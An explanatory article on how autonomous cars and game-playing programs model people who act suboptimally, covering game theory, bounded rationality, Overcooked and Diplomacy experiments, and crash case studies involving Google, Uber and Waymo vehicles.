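# How autonomous systems model people who do not behave optimally

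## What does it mean for a machine to model another driver?

An autonomous car's software does all the driving in the conditions for which regulators have approved it. To turn, merge or pull out safely, the car must estimate what the drivers, pedestrians and cyclists around it are about to do. People often don't choose the best action available, but many planning methods base their estimates on the simple assumption, borrowed from economics, that they do. Economists and psychologists have studied why people make worse choices since the 1950s, and roboticists now build some of their findings into machines.

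Here, modeling another driver means having a function that takes in a traffic situation and returns a probability for each thing the driver might do. The function has to predict the actions that affect the car accurately enough for the car to plan around them, but it doesn't have to resemble how the driver thinks.

### The loop inside the car

The software perceives, predicts, plans and acts in a loop. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go. Planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes prediction as a bridge between perception and planning. Waymo (2024), the Alphabet company that runs driverless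 taxis, gives much the same sequence for its own system. A planner typically works out the next few seconds of driving, but the car carries out only the first fraction of that plan before the loop starts again with fresh sensor data. The next pass can therefore correct a bad forecast if there is still time.

Engineers traditionally built each stage as a separate module. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that this gives each module a clear job and makes it fail in ways engineers can interpret. But the connections between modules are brittle. Perception can do well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning, and prediction can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Engineers train newer systems as a whole, using errors in the final driving to adjust every earlier stage. Waymo, Tesla and the British firm Wayve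 all do this, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, although Waymo keeps distinct components inside the network.

Waymo's system, at least, still predicts what other road users will do after the change. The system described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a single decoder both to predict their behaviour and to generate the car's own trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, lists both driving actions and predictions of other agents among the model's outputs. One can therefore still ask what assumptions about people underlie such a system's predictions, even where no engineer wrote them down.

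The other driver's actions depend partly on the car's, though the order of the loop hides this. A driver may brake for a car nosing into the junction but not for one that sits still. A forecast that ignores the car's own plan assumes that people will act the same way whatever the car does. A *human response model* instead gives the probability of each human action in a situation that includes the machine's action. The planner can use it to work out how people would probably respond to each of the car's options.

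### A left turn at a yellow light

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) opens with an autonomous car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A human driver coming the other way faces a yellow light. If the driver stops, the car can turn. If the driver tries to make the light and the car turns anyway, they collide.

A *reward* (economists also say payoff or utility) is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. The rewards below are illustrative round numbers and do not come from Kwon and colleagues.

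| | Driver stops | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car's reward if it waits | 0 | 0 |
| Car's reward if it turns | +1 | −100 |
| Driver's reward, expecting the car to wait | −1 | −3 |

Stopping costs the driver a short delay. Going costs more on average, because the light may turn red first and bring a fine.

Game theory is the mathematics of choices like these, where each side's result depends on what the other does. Game theorists call the other party an *opponent*, even when that party isn't hostile. The oncoming driver wants to avoid a crash as much as the car's passengers do. A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest expected reward, given what it believes others will do. Here the driver believes the car will wait, and −1 is higher than −3, so the driver's best response is to stop. The car's best response to a driver who stops is to turn. Stopping is also the driver's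 best response to a car that turns, because the reward for hitting it would be far below −3. The car turning and the driver stopping is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the others.

Chess is a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Traffic is *general-sum*, meaning that both sides can gain or lose together. In a zero-sum game, it makes sense for a planner to prepare for the opponent's most damaging move, since that move is also the opponent's best one. On the road, the most damaging move is a collision, which the other driver also strongly wants to avoid.

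The car's choice depends on the driver's, which depends on the car's, and so on without end. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids this regress by using a *leader-follower* (or Stackelberg) game, in which the car moves first and the driver responds after seeing the move. It also models each car's influence on only one human driver and holds everyone else fixed, presumably to keep the computation manageable.

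In symbols, following *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), let *x* be the present state of the road and *u*R the robot's planned actions. The planner first finds the human's best response to each plan, *u*H\*(*x*, *u*R). It then picks the plan that maximises the robot's own reward,

*R*R(*x*, *u*R, *u*H\*(*x*, *u*R)).

The problem takes a lot of computation to solve because one maximisation is nested inside another. The assumption that people are optimal is only in the inner maximisation, which a modeller can replace. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) allows a decision rule learned from human behaviour to be used instead, and acknowledges that a driver will inevitably depart from the modelling assumptions.

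The left turn is simpler than a full leader-follower game. The driver has to decide at speed, before the car has moved, on the expectation that it will stay put. All the planner needs is one number: the probability *p* that the driver goes. The expected reward of turning is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100) = 1 − 101*p*.

Waiting earns 0. The car should therefore turn only if *p* is below 1 in 101, a little under 1%.

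That standard is demanding. A model that always predicts "stop" and is right 49 times out of 50 doesn't meet it, because at *p* = 2% turning has an expected reward of −1.02, which is worse than sitting still. Engineers relying on observation alone would have to watch about 300 comparable drivers, and see none of them go, to be 95% confident that *p* was below the threshold. A larger penalty for collisions lowers the threshold further. If a collision counts as −1,000, the car needs *p* below 1 in 1,001.

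### Bounded rationality

The driver in the table stops because −1 is better than −3. A real driver has to decide in a second or two, without the table. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of his career studying how people's actual decisions differ from this kind of calculation.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) sets out three classical rules for choosing, and the car at the junction would behave differently under each. Under the max-min rule, an agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the car would wait for as long as anyone might come through. Under the certainty rule, each action has one known outcome, so a planner that assumed the other driver would behave optimally would turn at once. Under the third rule, the agent maximises expected reward, which gives the threshold of 1 in 101.

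A computer can follow any of these rules, but Simon doubted that people do. The rules require a person to attach a payoff to every possible outcome and rank all the outcomes consistently. The certainty rule also requires knowing what each action will bring, and the expected-reward rule requires knowing how probable each result is. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed to replace this "global rationality" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the idea got that name in 1957. The term now also covers theories of how people ought to decide, but a car's planner needs theories of how they actually decide.

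Simon estimated that the middle game in chess allows about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. In a rough trial, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences when he looked for clearly won positions instead of grading every position.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) wrote that rationality is "bounded when it falls short of omniscience". It usually falls short because people do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. He first met the problem in Milwaukee in 1934–5, where two agencies jointly ran the city's playgrounds. Their heads agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have balanced the marginal returns of the two, but nobody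 had a way to measure those returns.

According to Simon, people instead *satisfice*, which means they look through the options only until they find one that is good enough. Someone selling a house may fix an acceptable price and take the first offer above it. A driver who holds speed because nothing ahead looks wrong may be doing something similar, without ever comparing −1 with −3. Simon did not call this irrational, but he noted that the economist Gary Becker would, since Becker applied the word to any deviation from maximising utility.

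### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

Suppose the oncoming driver goes, although the model rated stopping as the better action. The driver may have misjudged the distance or looked away at the wrong moment. Random errors happen in both directions, so other drivers will brake for lights they could easily have made. The noisy-rational model, long popular in robotics, accounts for such errors by giving better actions exponentially higher probability without ruling out worse ones.

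Another explanation is that the driver reasons only shallowly about the car. Going has a cost of only 3 in the table because the driver expects the car to wait, and so leaves a crash out of the calculation. A driver who took one more step and considered that the car's plan might depend on them stopping would have a much stronger reason to brake. Level-k models classify people by how many of these reasoning steps they take.

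Systematic bias pushes many drivers the same way, so more data will not average it out as it would random slips. Kwon and colleagues imagine a driver who has a 95% chance of getting through a light before it turns red. Slowing down is still rational because failure could mean a ticket or a collision, but a risk-seeking driver goes anyway. Risk-aware models, such as cumulative prospect theory, describe how people distort probabilities, gains and losses in such cases.

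The driver may also have made no mistake, and the modeller may have the rewards wrong. If a lorry is following too closely, stopping might be worth −4 to the driver instead of −1, and a perfectly rational driver would go, which is worth −3. The modeller can also be wrong about what the driver knows, for instance if a parked van hides the junction from the driver. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the robot to know the rewards and probabilities that bear on the person's decision. Sarkar's University of Waterloo thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, reports that people in real traffic rarely choose the action that is optimal according to a computational model, and that their preferences are hard to infer from data. Some of the gap between their behaviour and the optimum may therefore be due to errors in the model. To represent differences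 in information, Sarkar uses *hypergames*, in which the agents hold different views of the game they are playing, and applies them to situations where something blocks a road user's view.

One observed choice fits all four explanations. Changing the circumstances can help to separate them. The driver with a lorry behind will stop once the lorry has gone, while a biased driver will tend to go whether or not the lorry is there. A model that treats every surprise as human error can make the car too cautious or dangerous. Suppose that one oncoming driver in 20 has a lorry close behind and always goes, and that the rest always stop. A model that treats the difference as noise gives every driver a 5% chance of going, so the car never turns, although it safely could 19 times out of 20. If only one driver in 200 has a lorry behind, the same model gives 0.5%, which is under the threshold, so the car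 turns every time and hits every driver who has a lorry behind.

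## Why does the best reply to an optimal opponent fail against a real person?

Programs that assume an optimal opponent have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and their developers never had to work out what mistakes people make. The assumption is safe in these games because two-player zero-sum games have a mathematical property that traffic lacks.

### The guarantee in zero-sum games

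If a win at rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does. This is true even if the opponent plays rock every time. Someone who noticed the habit could switch to paper and win every round, so the opponent's mistake doesn't hurt the random player, but the random player fails to take advantage of it.

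John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a player at least a certain average result, *v*, whatever the opponent does. In equilibrium, the player averages *v* and the opponent is already playing a best response, so the opponent cannot do better by changing strategy. Since one side's loss is the other's gain, no change can push the player below *v* either. While the player keeps to this strategy, the opponent's mistakes therefore either help the player or make no difference.

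In rock-paper-scissors, only the equilibrium strategy of playing each option with equal probability guarantees an average score of at least 0 against any opponent. Always playing rock is also a best response to an opponent who uses that strategy, because every strategy averages 0 against that opponent. But it loses every round if the opponent switches to always playing paper.

Developers usually look for equilibrium strategies through *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) credits the guarantee for the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker. Libratus, for example, beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017.

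In a general-sum game, the proof fails at its last step because a move that is bad for one player may be bad for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the program picks the branch where an optimal human would limit its score to 3. The human makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the other game, both players receive the same reward. The program picks the branch where an optimal partner would earn them 8, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result available.

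### What the assumption costs at the junction

The left turn has the same structure as the second game. A car that assumes an optimal driver turns, expecting +1. Suppose that the true chance of the driver going is 0.119, which is the figure the noisy-rational model gives for rewards of −1 and −3 when its rationality coefficient is 1. The expected reward of turning is then

1 − 101 × 0.119 ≈ −11,

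against 0 for waiting. Over 1,000 such turns, the car would gain 1 on 881 occasions and lose 100 on the other 119.

The opposite error causes a much smaller loss. A car that waits for a driver who was going to stop gives up a reward of 1. If the car waits, the driver also loses only 2 by making a mistake. The mistake leads to a collision only because the car assumed the driver would not make it.

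In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium strategy is also the safe one, but at the junction the car's equilibrium strategy is to turn, while the safe option is to wait.

These calculations ignore the car's constant replanning, which may let it brake halfway. But replanning doesn't remove the problem if every new plan makes the same assumption. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that computed the best joint plan for itself and its partner, took one step, checked its partner's move and replanned. Its score still dropped drastically when its partner was a program that imitated people. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the planner kept predicting that its partner would move optimally, but the partner was much slower.

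### Misread goals and plans that need a perfect partner

Assuming optimality can also make a machine misread what someone wants. A car that assumes every driver is optimal has to infer that one who goes at a yellow light is in an unusual hurry or cares little about fines. It may then predict the driver's next few moves from a motive the driver doesn't have.

Kwon and colleagues had people and a robot stack cups together. The participants could build an unstable tower that was worth more on average or a stable one with a guaranteed reward, and they overwhelmingly chose the stable one. The noisy-rational model allows for mistakes, but it still treats the option with the higher average reward as the more likely goal. A robot using this model therefore predicted the unstable tower, got in the person's way and had to replan.

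Sometimes the best reply fails even though the person has made no mistake. In the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together for the soups they serve. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes the fewest moves, and a player who dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes. A program trained only with partners who cooked onion soup ruined that player's tomato soup.

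Even a machine that correctly identifies the other person's goal may choose a plan that works only if that person responds well. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, the human is better placed to fetch onions and the program to deliver soup, but the human heads for a plate, evidently meaning to deliver. A program that assumes optimal play will predict that the human will turn back for an onion, so it will keep heading for a plate too, and both will end up doing the same job while a pot is still half full.

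### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked* to measure how much this matters. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchen layouts require different kinds of coordination. In some, the cooks easily block each other, and in one, neither cook can finish a soup alone.

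The researchers trained one program by self-play and another in a small population of programs that practised together. For a third, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a simple model to imitate the players. The third program then learned to score well with this model as its partner.

The first two programs did very well with partners like themselves. Carroll and colleagues also paired them with a second imitator, trained on separate human games. With that partner, the two programs struggled to match even a program that copied people, while the program trained with a human model did much better.

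The team then recruited 60 people online and assigned each person one of the three programs for all five kitchens. The program trained with a human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored statistically significantly higher than both self-play (p = .01) and the population method (p < .01).

This result is weaker than the simulation suggested. Before the analysis, the team removed 41 games, mostly ones where people ignored the cooking and tested how the program would react. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The removed games are arguably relevant to driving, because drivers and pedestrians may test an autonomous car in the same way.

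Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people narrowed the gap by learning the programs' habits. In one kitchen, the self-play cook always went round the counter in the same direction and kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until the person gave up and moved. Players had 400 time steps to learn this, whereas an oncoming driver usually meets an autonomous car only once.

The experiment also shows that using a human model doesn't guarantee better results. In two kitchens the imitator was a very poor model of people, and the program trained with it gained less. A planner that used one imitator to predict the other often got stuck in a loop and served little or nothing.

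### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which countries compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Armies are often too weak to advance alone, so players must support each other's moves, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

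In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no human data, for both the full seven-player game and a two-player version, France against Austria. Because the two versions use the same map and rules, comparing them comes close to a controlled test of the guarantee. Each player's score is a share of a fixed total.

| DORA's opponents | DORA's score | Equal share |
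|---|---|---|
| One top human player, two-player game | 87% | 50% |
| Six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Six copies of DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5% | 14.3% |

The two-player result comes from 26 games and falls to 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, DORA played well only among copies of itself. Without them it scored below an equal share, although a single SearchBot among six copies of DORA did far worse, at 1.1%.

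Seven-player *Diplomacy* is also zero-sum, since the scores always add up to the same total, but the guarantee also requires that there be only two players. With more than two, one opponent's mistake can benefit another opponent, and two players can cooperate to gain at a third's expense.

In the last row of the table, DORA's partners were trained by the same method, so human carelessness can't explain why the two versions couldn't work together. Each had settled into a different equilibrium, with its own conventions about who attacks and who supports. Some of what looks in the other rows like a failure to allow for human error is therefore a failure to share human conventions. Both matter on the road, where drivers make mistakes but also follow local customs about who goes first. A car could violate those customs while playing its part in a good equilibrium.

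The two-player guarantee also requires an exact equilibrium, and DORA only approximates one. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play.

In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues entered the program DORA in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, and the people didn't know which player was the program. DORA's average score was 13%, which ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who played at least five games. A new program, Diplodocus-High, came first with an average of 27%.

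Diplodocus starts from a model that imitates human players. In its planning, each player is assumed to maximise

*u* − *λD*,

where *u* is the ordinary reward, *D* measures how far the player's strategy departs from the imitation model, and *λ* sets the penalty for departing. A large *λ* gives typical human play and a small one gives play aimed at winning. The program models the other players with a range of values and uses a low one for its own moves, so it can predict people without copying their mistakes.

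The standard errors are wide, at 3 percentage points for DORA and 4 for Diplodocus-High. DORA's 13% is indistinguishable from an equal share, so it did about as well as the average player in a mixed field, but much worse than it had in two-player games. The gap between the two programs is nearly three standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Nor do the results show that it is clearly better than a simpler program that plays a best response to the imitation model and averaged 23%.

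Starting from human data was not enough to keep one program playing like people once it trained freely by self-play. It scored 15% in games among programs, while Diplodocus-High scored 28%.

### Later work with unfamiliar partners

As an alternative explanation of their results, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work if the programs trained in many kitchens instead of one, because they would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this six years later in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025).

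Jha and colleagues argue that self-play gets stuck in cooperative games because two copies of an agent that find a workable convention have no reason to try another. In a zero-sum game, each copy gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so training keeps producing new situations. To keep the situations changing in a cooperative game, Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts, and trained by self-play with no human data.

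They then tested the program with 80 people in two kitchens it had never encountered. It scored higher than a program trained in those same kitchens with a varied population of partners, but lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random. People still rated the new program the best to work with, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues think its readiness to adapt may have lowered its score when the person was playing badly.

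That is serious evidence against blaming self-play itself. But varied kitchens don't entirely remove private conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that a program trained Jha's way lost about half its potential score in a simple foraging game when both the partner and the locations were new. Their own method also varied the partners during training, including half-trained ones that played poorly. In a test with 73 people and six methods, which did not include E3T, their program earned the highest team score in the two kitchens they used.

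Zhang and colleagues give an example of a program that drops the assumption. Its cook is holding an onion and can choose between two pots. With a well-trained partner, the cook uses the nearest pot, which is efficient if the partner then adds an onion too. With a poorly trained partner, it walks to the other pot and completes a soup there without help. The partners in this example were also programs. When the partners were people, the program's internal estimate of their skill only loosely matched how experienced they said they were.

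Two smaller reports also support preparing for different kinds of partners. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a program that inferred its partner's strategy earned higher team scores than two alternatives. The study collected data from 119 people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports good results with 40 people for a program trained with varied, suboptimal partners. All these teams tested their own methods, in short games where players lost a few points for a mistake.

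### When the assumption is reasonable

Assuming optimality is attractive mainly because it requires no human data. An engineer who knows the rules and rewards can compute a best response for a junction where nobody has recorded any drivers. Human data is expensive, and a small amount may not help much.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) trained stand-ins for people on more than 100,000 recorded two-player games, then paired programs with them.

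| Program | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Best response to an imitator | Full collection | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning is a form of self-play designed to stop programs from developing private codes. Without using human games, it beat the method that had a small set of them and came close to the one that had them all, even though that method had the advantage of data from the same collection as the stand-ins. A lack of human data therefore can't be the only reason plain self-play scored low. The stand-ins imitate skilled players who use a known set of conventions, and real people may be harder to work with.

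The assumption is also often accurate when one option is clearly better. Suppose the oncoming driver gains 5 more from stopping than from going, instead of 2 more, perhaps because the light is about to turn red and a police car is waiting at the corner. With the same coefficient as before, the noisy-rational model puts the chance of going at about 0.7%. That is below the threshold of 1 in 101, and turning is worth about +0.3. A car that assumed a perfect driver would make the same decision as one that allowed for mistakes, with much less computation. The assumption is least reliable when the two options are close in value, as they are for a driver who meets a yellow light at an awkward distance.

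## What has happened on public roads?

A prediction can go wrong even when one option is clearly better for the other driver, if the car's software identifies the wrong option as the better one. This probably happened on 14 February 2016, when a test car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, hit a public bus in Mountain View, California.

### The bus on El Camino Real

Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) gives Google's account of a crash between one of its self-driving cars and a bus on El Camino Real, where the right-hand lanes are wide enough for two lines of traffic. A few weeks before the crash, Google had begun programming its cars to hug the kerb in these lanes before a right turn, as human drivers do, so that traffic going straight on could pass on the left. The car pulled over to the kerb, detected sandbags around a storm drain in its path and stopped. It waited for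 some vehicles to pass, then began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and struck the side of the bus, which was travelling at 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

The test driver saw the bus in the mirror about three seconds before the collision but did not take control, because the driver also believed that it would stop or slow down. BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* (2016) quotes this account from the accident report that Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody was hurt.

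The usual reading of the crash is that the bus driver had little reason to yield, so the car's model of the driver was wrong even though the driver made no error. Most of the evidence supports this. Pritchard (2016), in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*, reports that several cars ahead of the bus had already passed the Google car when the light turned green. Footage shows little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle ahead. The Google car had also signalled a right turn, according to SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016), and if the indicator was still on, it pointed away from the bus. A driver who knew this could reasonably expect the car to stay where it was.

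Braking would also have been harder for the bus than for a car. A bus "doesn't stop in an instant", the transit agency's spokeswoman said in The Mercury News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus near Mountain View headquarters* (2016). At 15 mph, a bus covers about 20 metres in three seconds. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs about 22 metres to stop. Braking twice as hard shortens that to about 14 metres, but would have been rougher for the 15 passengers on board. The driver could probably have stopped, but only by reacting quickly to a car moving slower than walking pace.

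Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, disputed part of this. In *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016), he says he believes the car was moving before the bus started to pass it, and calls the question of responsibility "not black and white". If he was right, the bus driver had some chance to notice that the car was moving. The transit agency concluded from the video that its driver was not responsible, but it was judging its own employee, and an independent claims adjuster had not yet decided who was liable.

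The prediction could have failed even if the bus driver made no mistake, because the situation had two equilibria. If the car pulls out, the bus driver's best response is to brake, and if the bus keeps going, the car's best response is to wait. The software predicted the first outcome, while the bus driver was probably counting on the second. Separately trained copies of DORA failed to cooperate in *Diplomacy* for much the same reason. Allowing for random human error would not have fixed the prediction, because a noisy-rational model that overestimated the driver's reward for yielding would still have rated yielding as the more likely action.

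Google may have programmed only half of a local convention. A turning car that keeps close to the kerb leaves space for others to pass, and the drivers who pass treat that space as their own lane. The rule that the vehicle behind gives way to the one ahead works in single file, but here there were two lines of traffic in one lane.

After the crash, Google tested thousands of variations of it in simulation and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The change would have helped in this case, but someone driving a small car past the kerb with the same short gap ahead might also have kept going, for most of the same reasons.

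### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had predicted.

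Uber's software first classified each object and then predicted its path from the typical goal of objects in that class and the object's previous positions. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, although it could extrapolate from their movement for as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's previous positions.

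| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
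| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to where she was crossing and to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from marked crossings. Uber had used motorised dummies to train the operators for such encounters, but had not designed the software to account for them.

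The software in effect assumed that pedestrians obey the rules. This is different from assuming that they choose optimally, because crossing an empty road away from a crossing may be a sensible choice. In this case the woman probably did make a mistake. The NTSB called her behaviour unsafe and found a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment. It could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake. She was already crossing when the radar first detected her, so the software could have predicted her path much better, without any model of her reasons, by extending her movement in a straight line.

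A correct prediction at any point in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.7 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at that speed.

When the software did recognise the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, it held off braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and the delay also gave the operator time to take over. If the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact.

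This design relied on the operator, which was a second assumption about how a person would behave. She had spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the collision, so bad path prediction alone doesn't explain her death.

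Uber had reason to doubt its assumption about operators. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls *automation complacency*. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though it checked the in-car video infrequently. In autumn 2017, it also cut from two operators in each car to one.

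Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be optimistic. Even so, they suggest that a car can make up for a badly wrong prediction by braking at the last moment.

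After the crash, Uber changed its software to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere, keep a record of an object's earlier positions, and act without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the better model of pedestrians contributed.

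### Crashes involving driverless Waymos

The cars in Mountain View and Tempe were prototypes with a person at the wheel. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and they have driven enough miles for researchers to look for patterns and calculate crash rates.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the reports that Waymo filed with US regulators between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026. It covers 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over what was probably more than 100 million miles of driving.

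| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone hit a moving Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| The crash did not involve contact with the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Only some of these crashes are evidence of how well the software predicts people. In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light and could do little about the driver behind. The 13 crashes into a moving Waymo and the six into a yielding one are more informative, because the Waymo's braking may have surprised the driver behind.

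When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not approved to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past a slip road. Four vehicles joined the motorway and passed it safely. The fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waiting always scored 0 in the left-turn example, but on a motorway it can cause a crash, so a planner can't treat stopping as a safe default.

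In December, a Waymo in Palo Alto stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was entering it against a red light, and the cyclist rode into the side of the car. Understanding AI suggests that the two might have missed each other if the Waymo had kept moving, in which case yielding put the car in the cyclist's path.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, faster than a human driver could have done. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit began 40 feet away. The quick braking doesn't settle whether the car should already have been going more slowly in a place where children were likely to appear.

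The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, which sometimes leave out why the car stopped. It also has no comparison group, which matters because human drivers often rear-end each other too. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that US car insurers fund.

Companies that run autonomous cars must report minor bumps that human drivers would never mention to the police. To make the figures comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the crash accounts and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. The researchers then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes per mile with the rate of police-reported crashes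 among human drivers in the same areas and years.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hitting it from behind | 40% lower |

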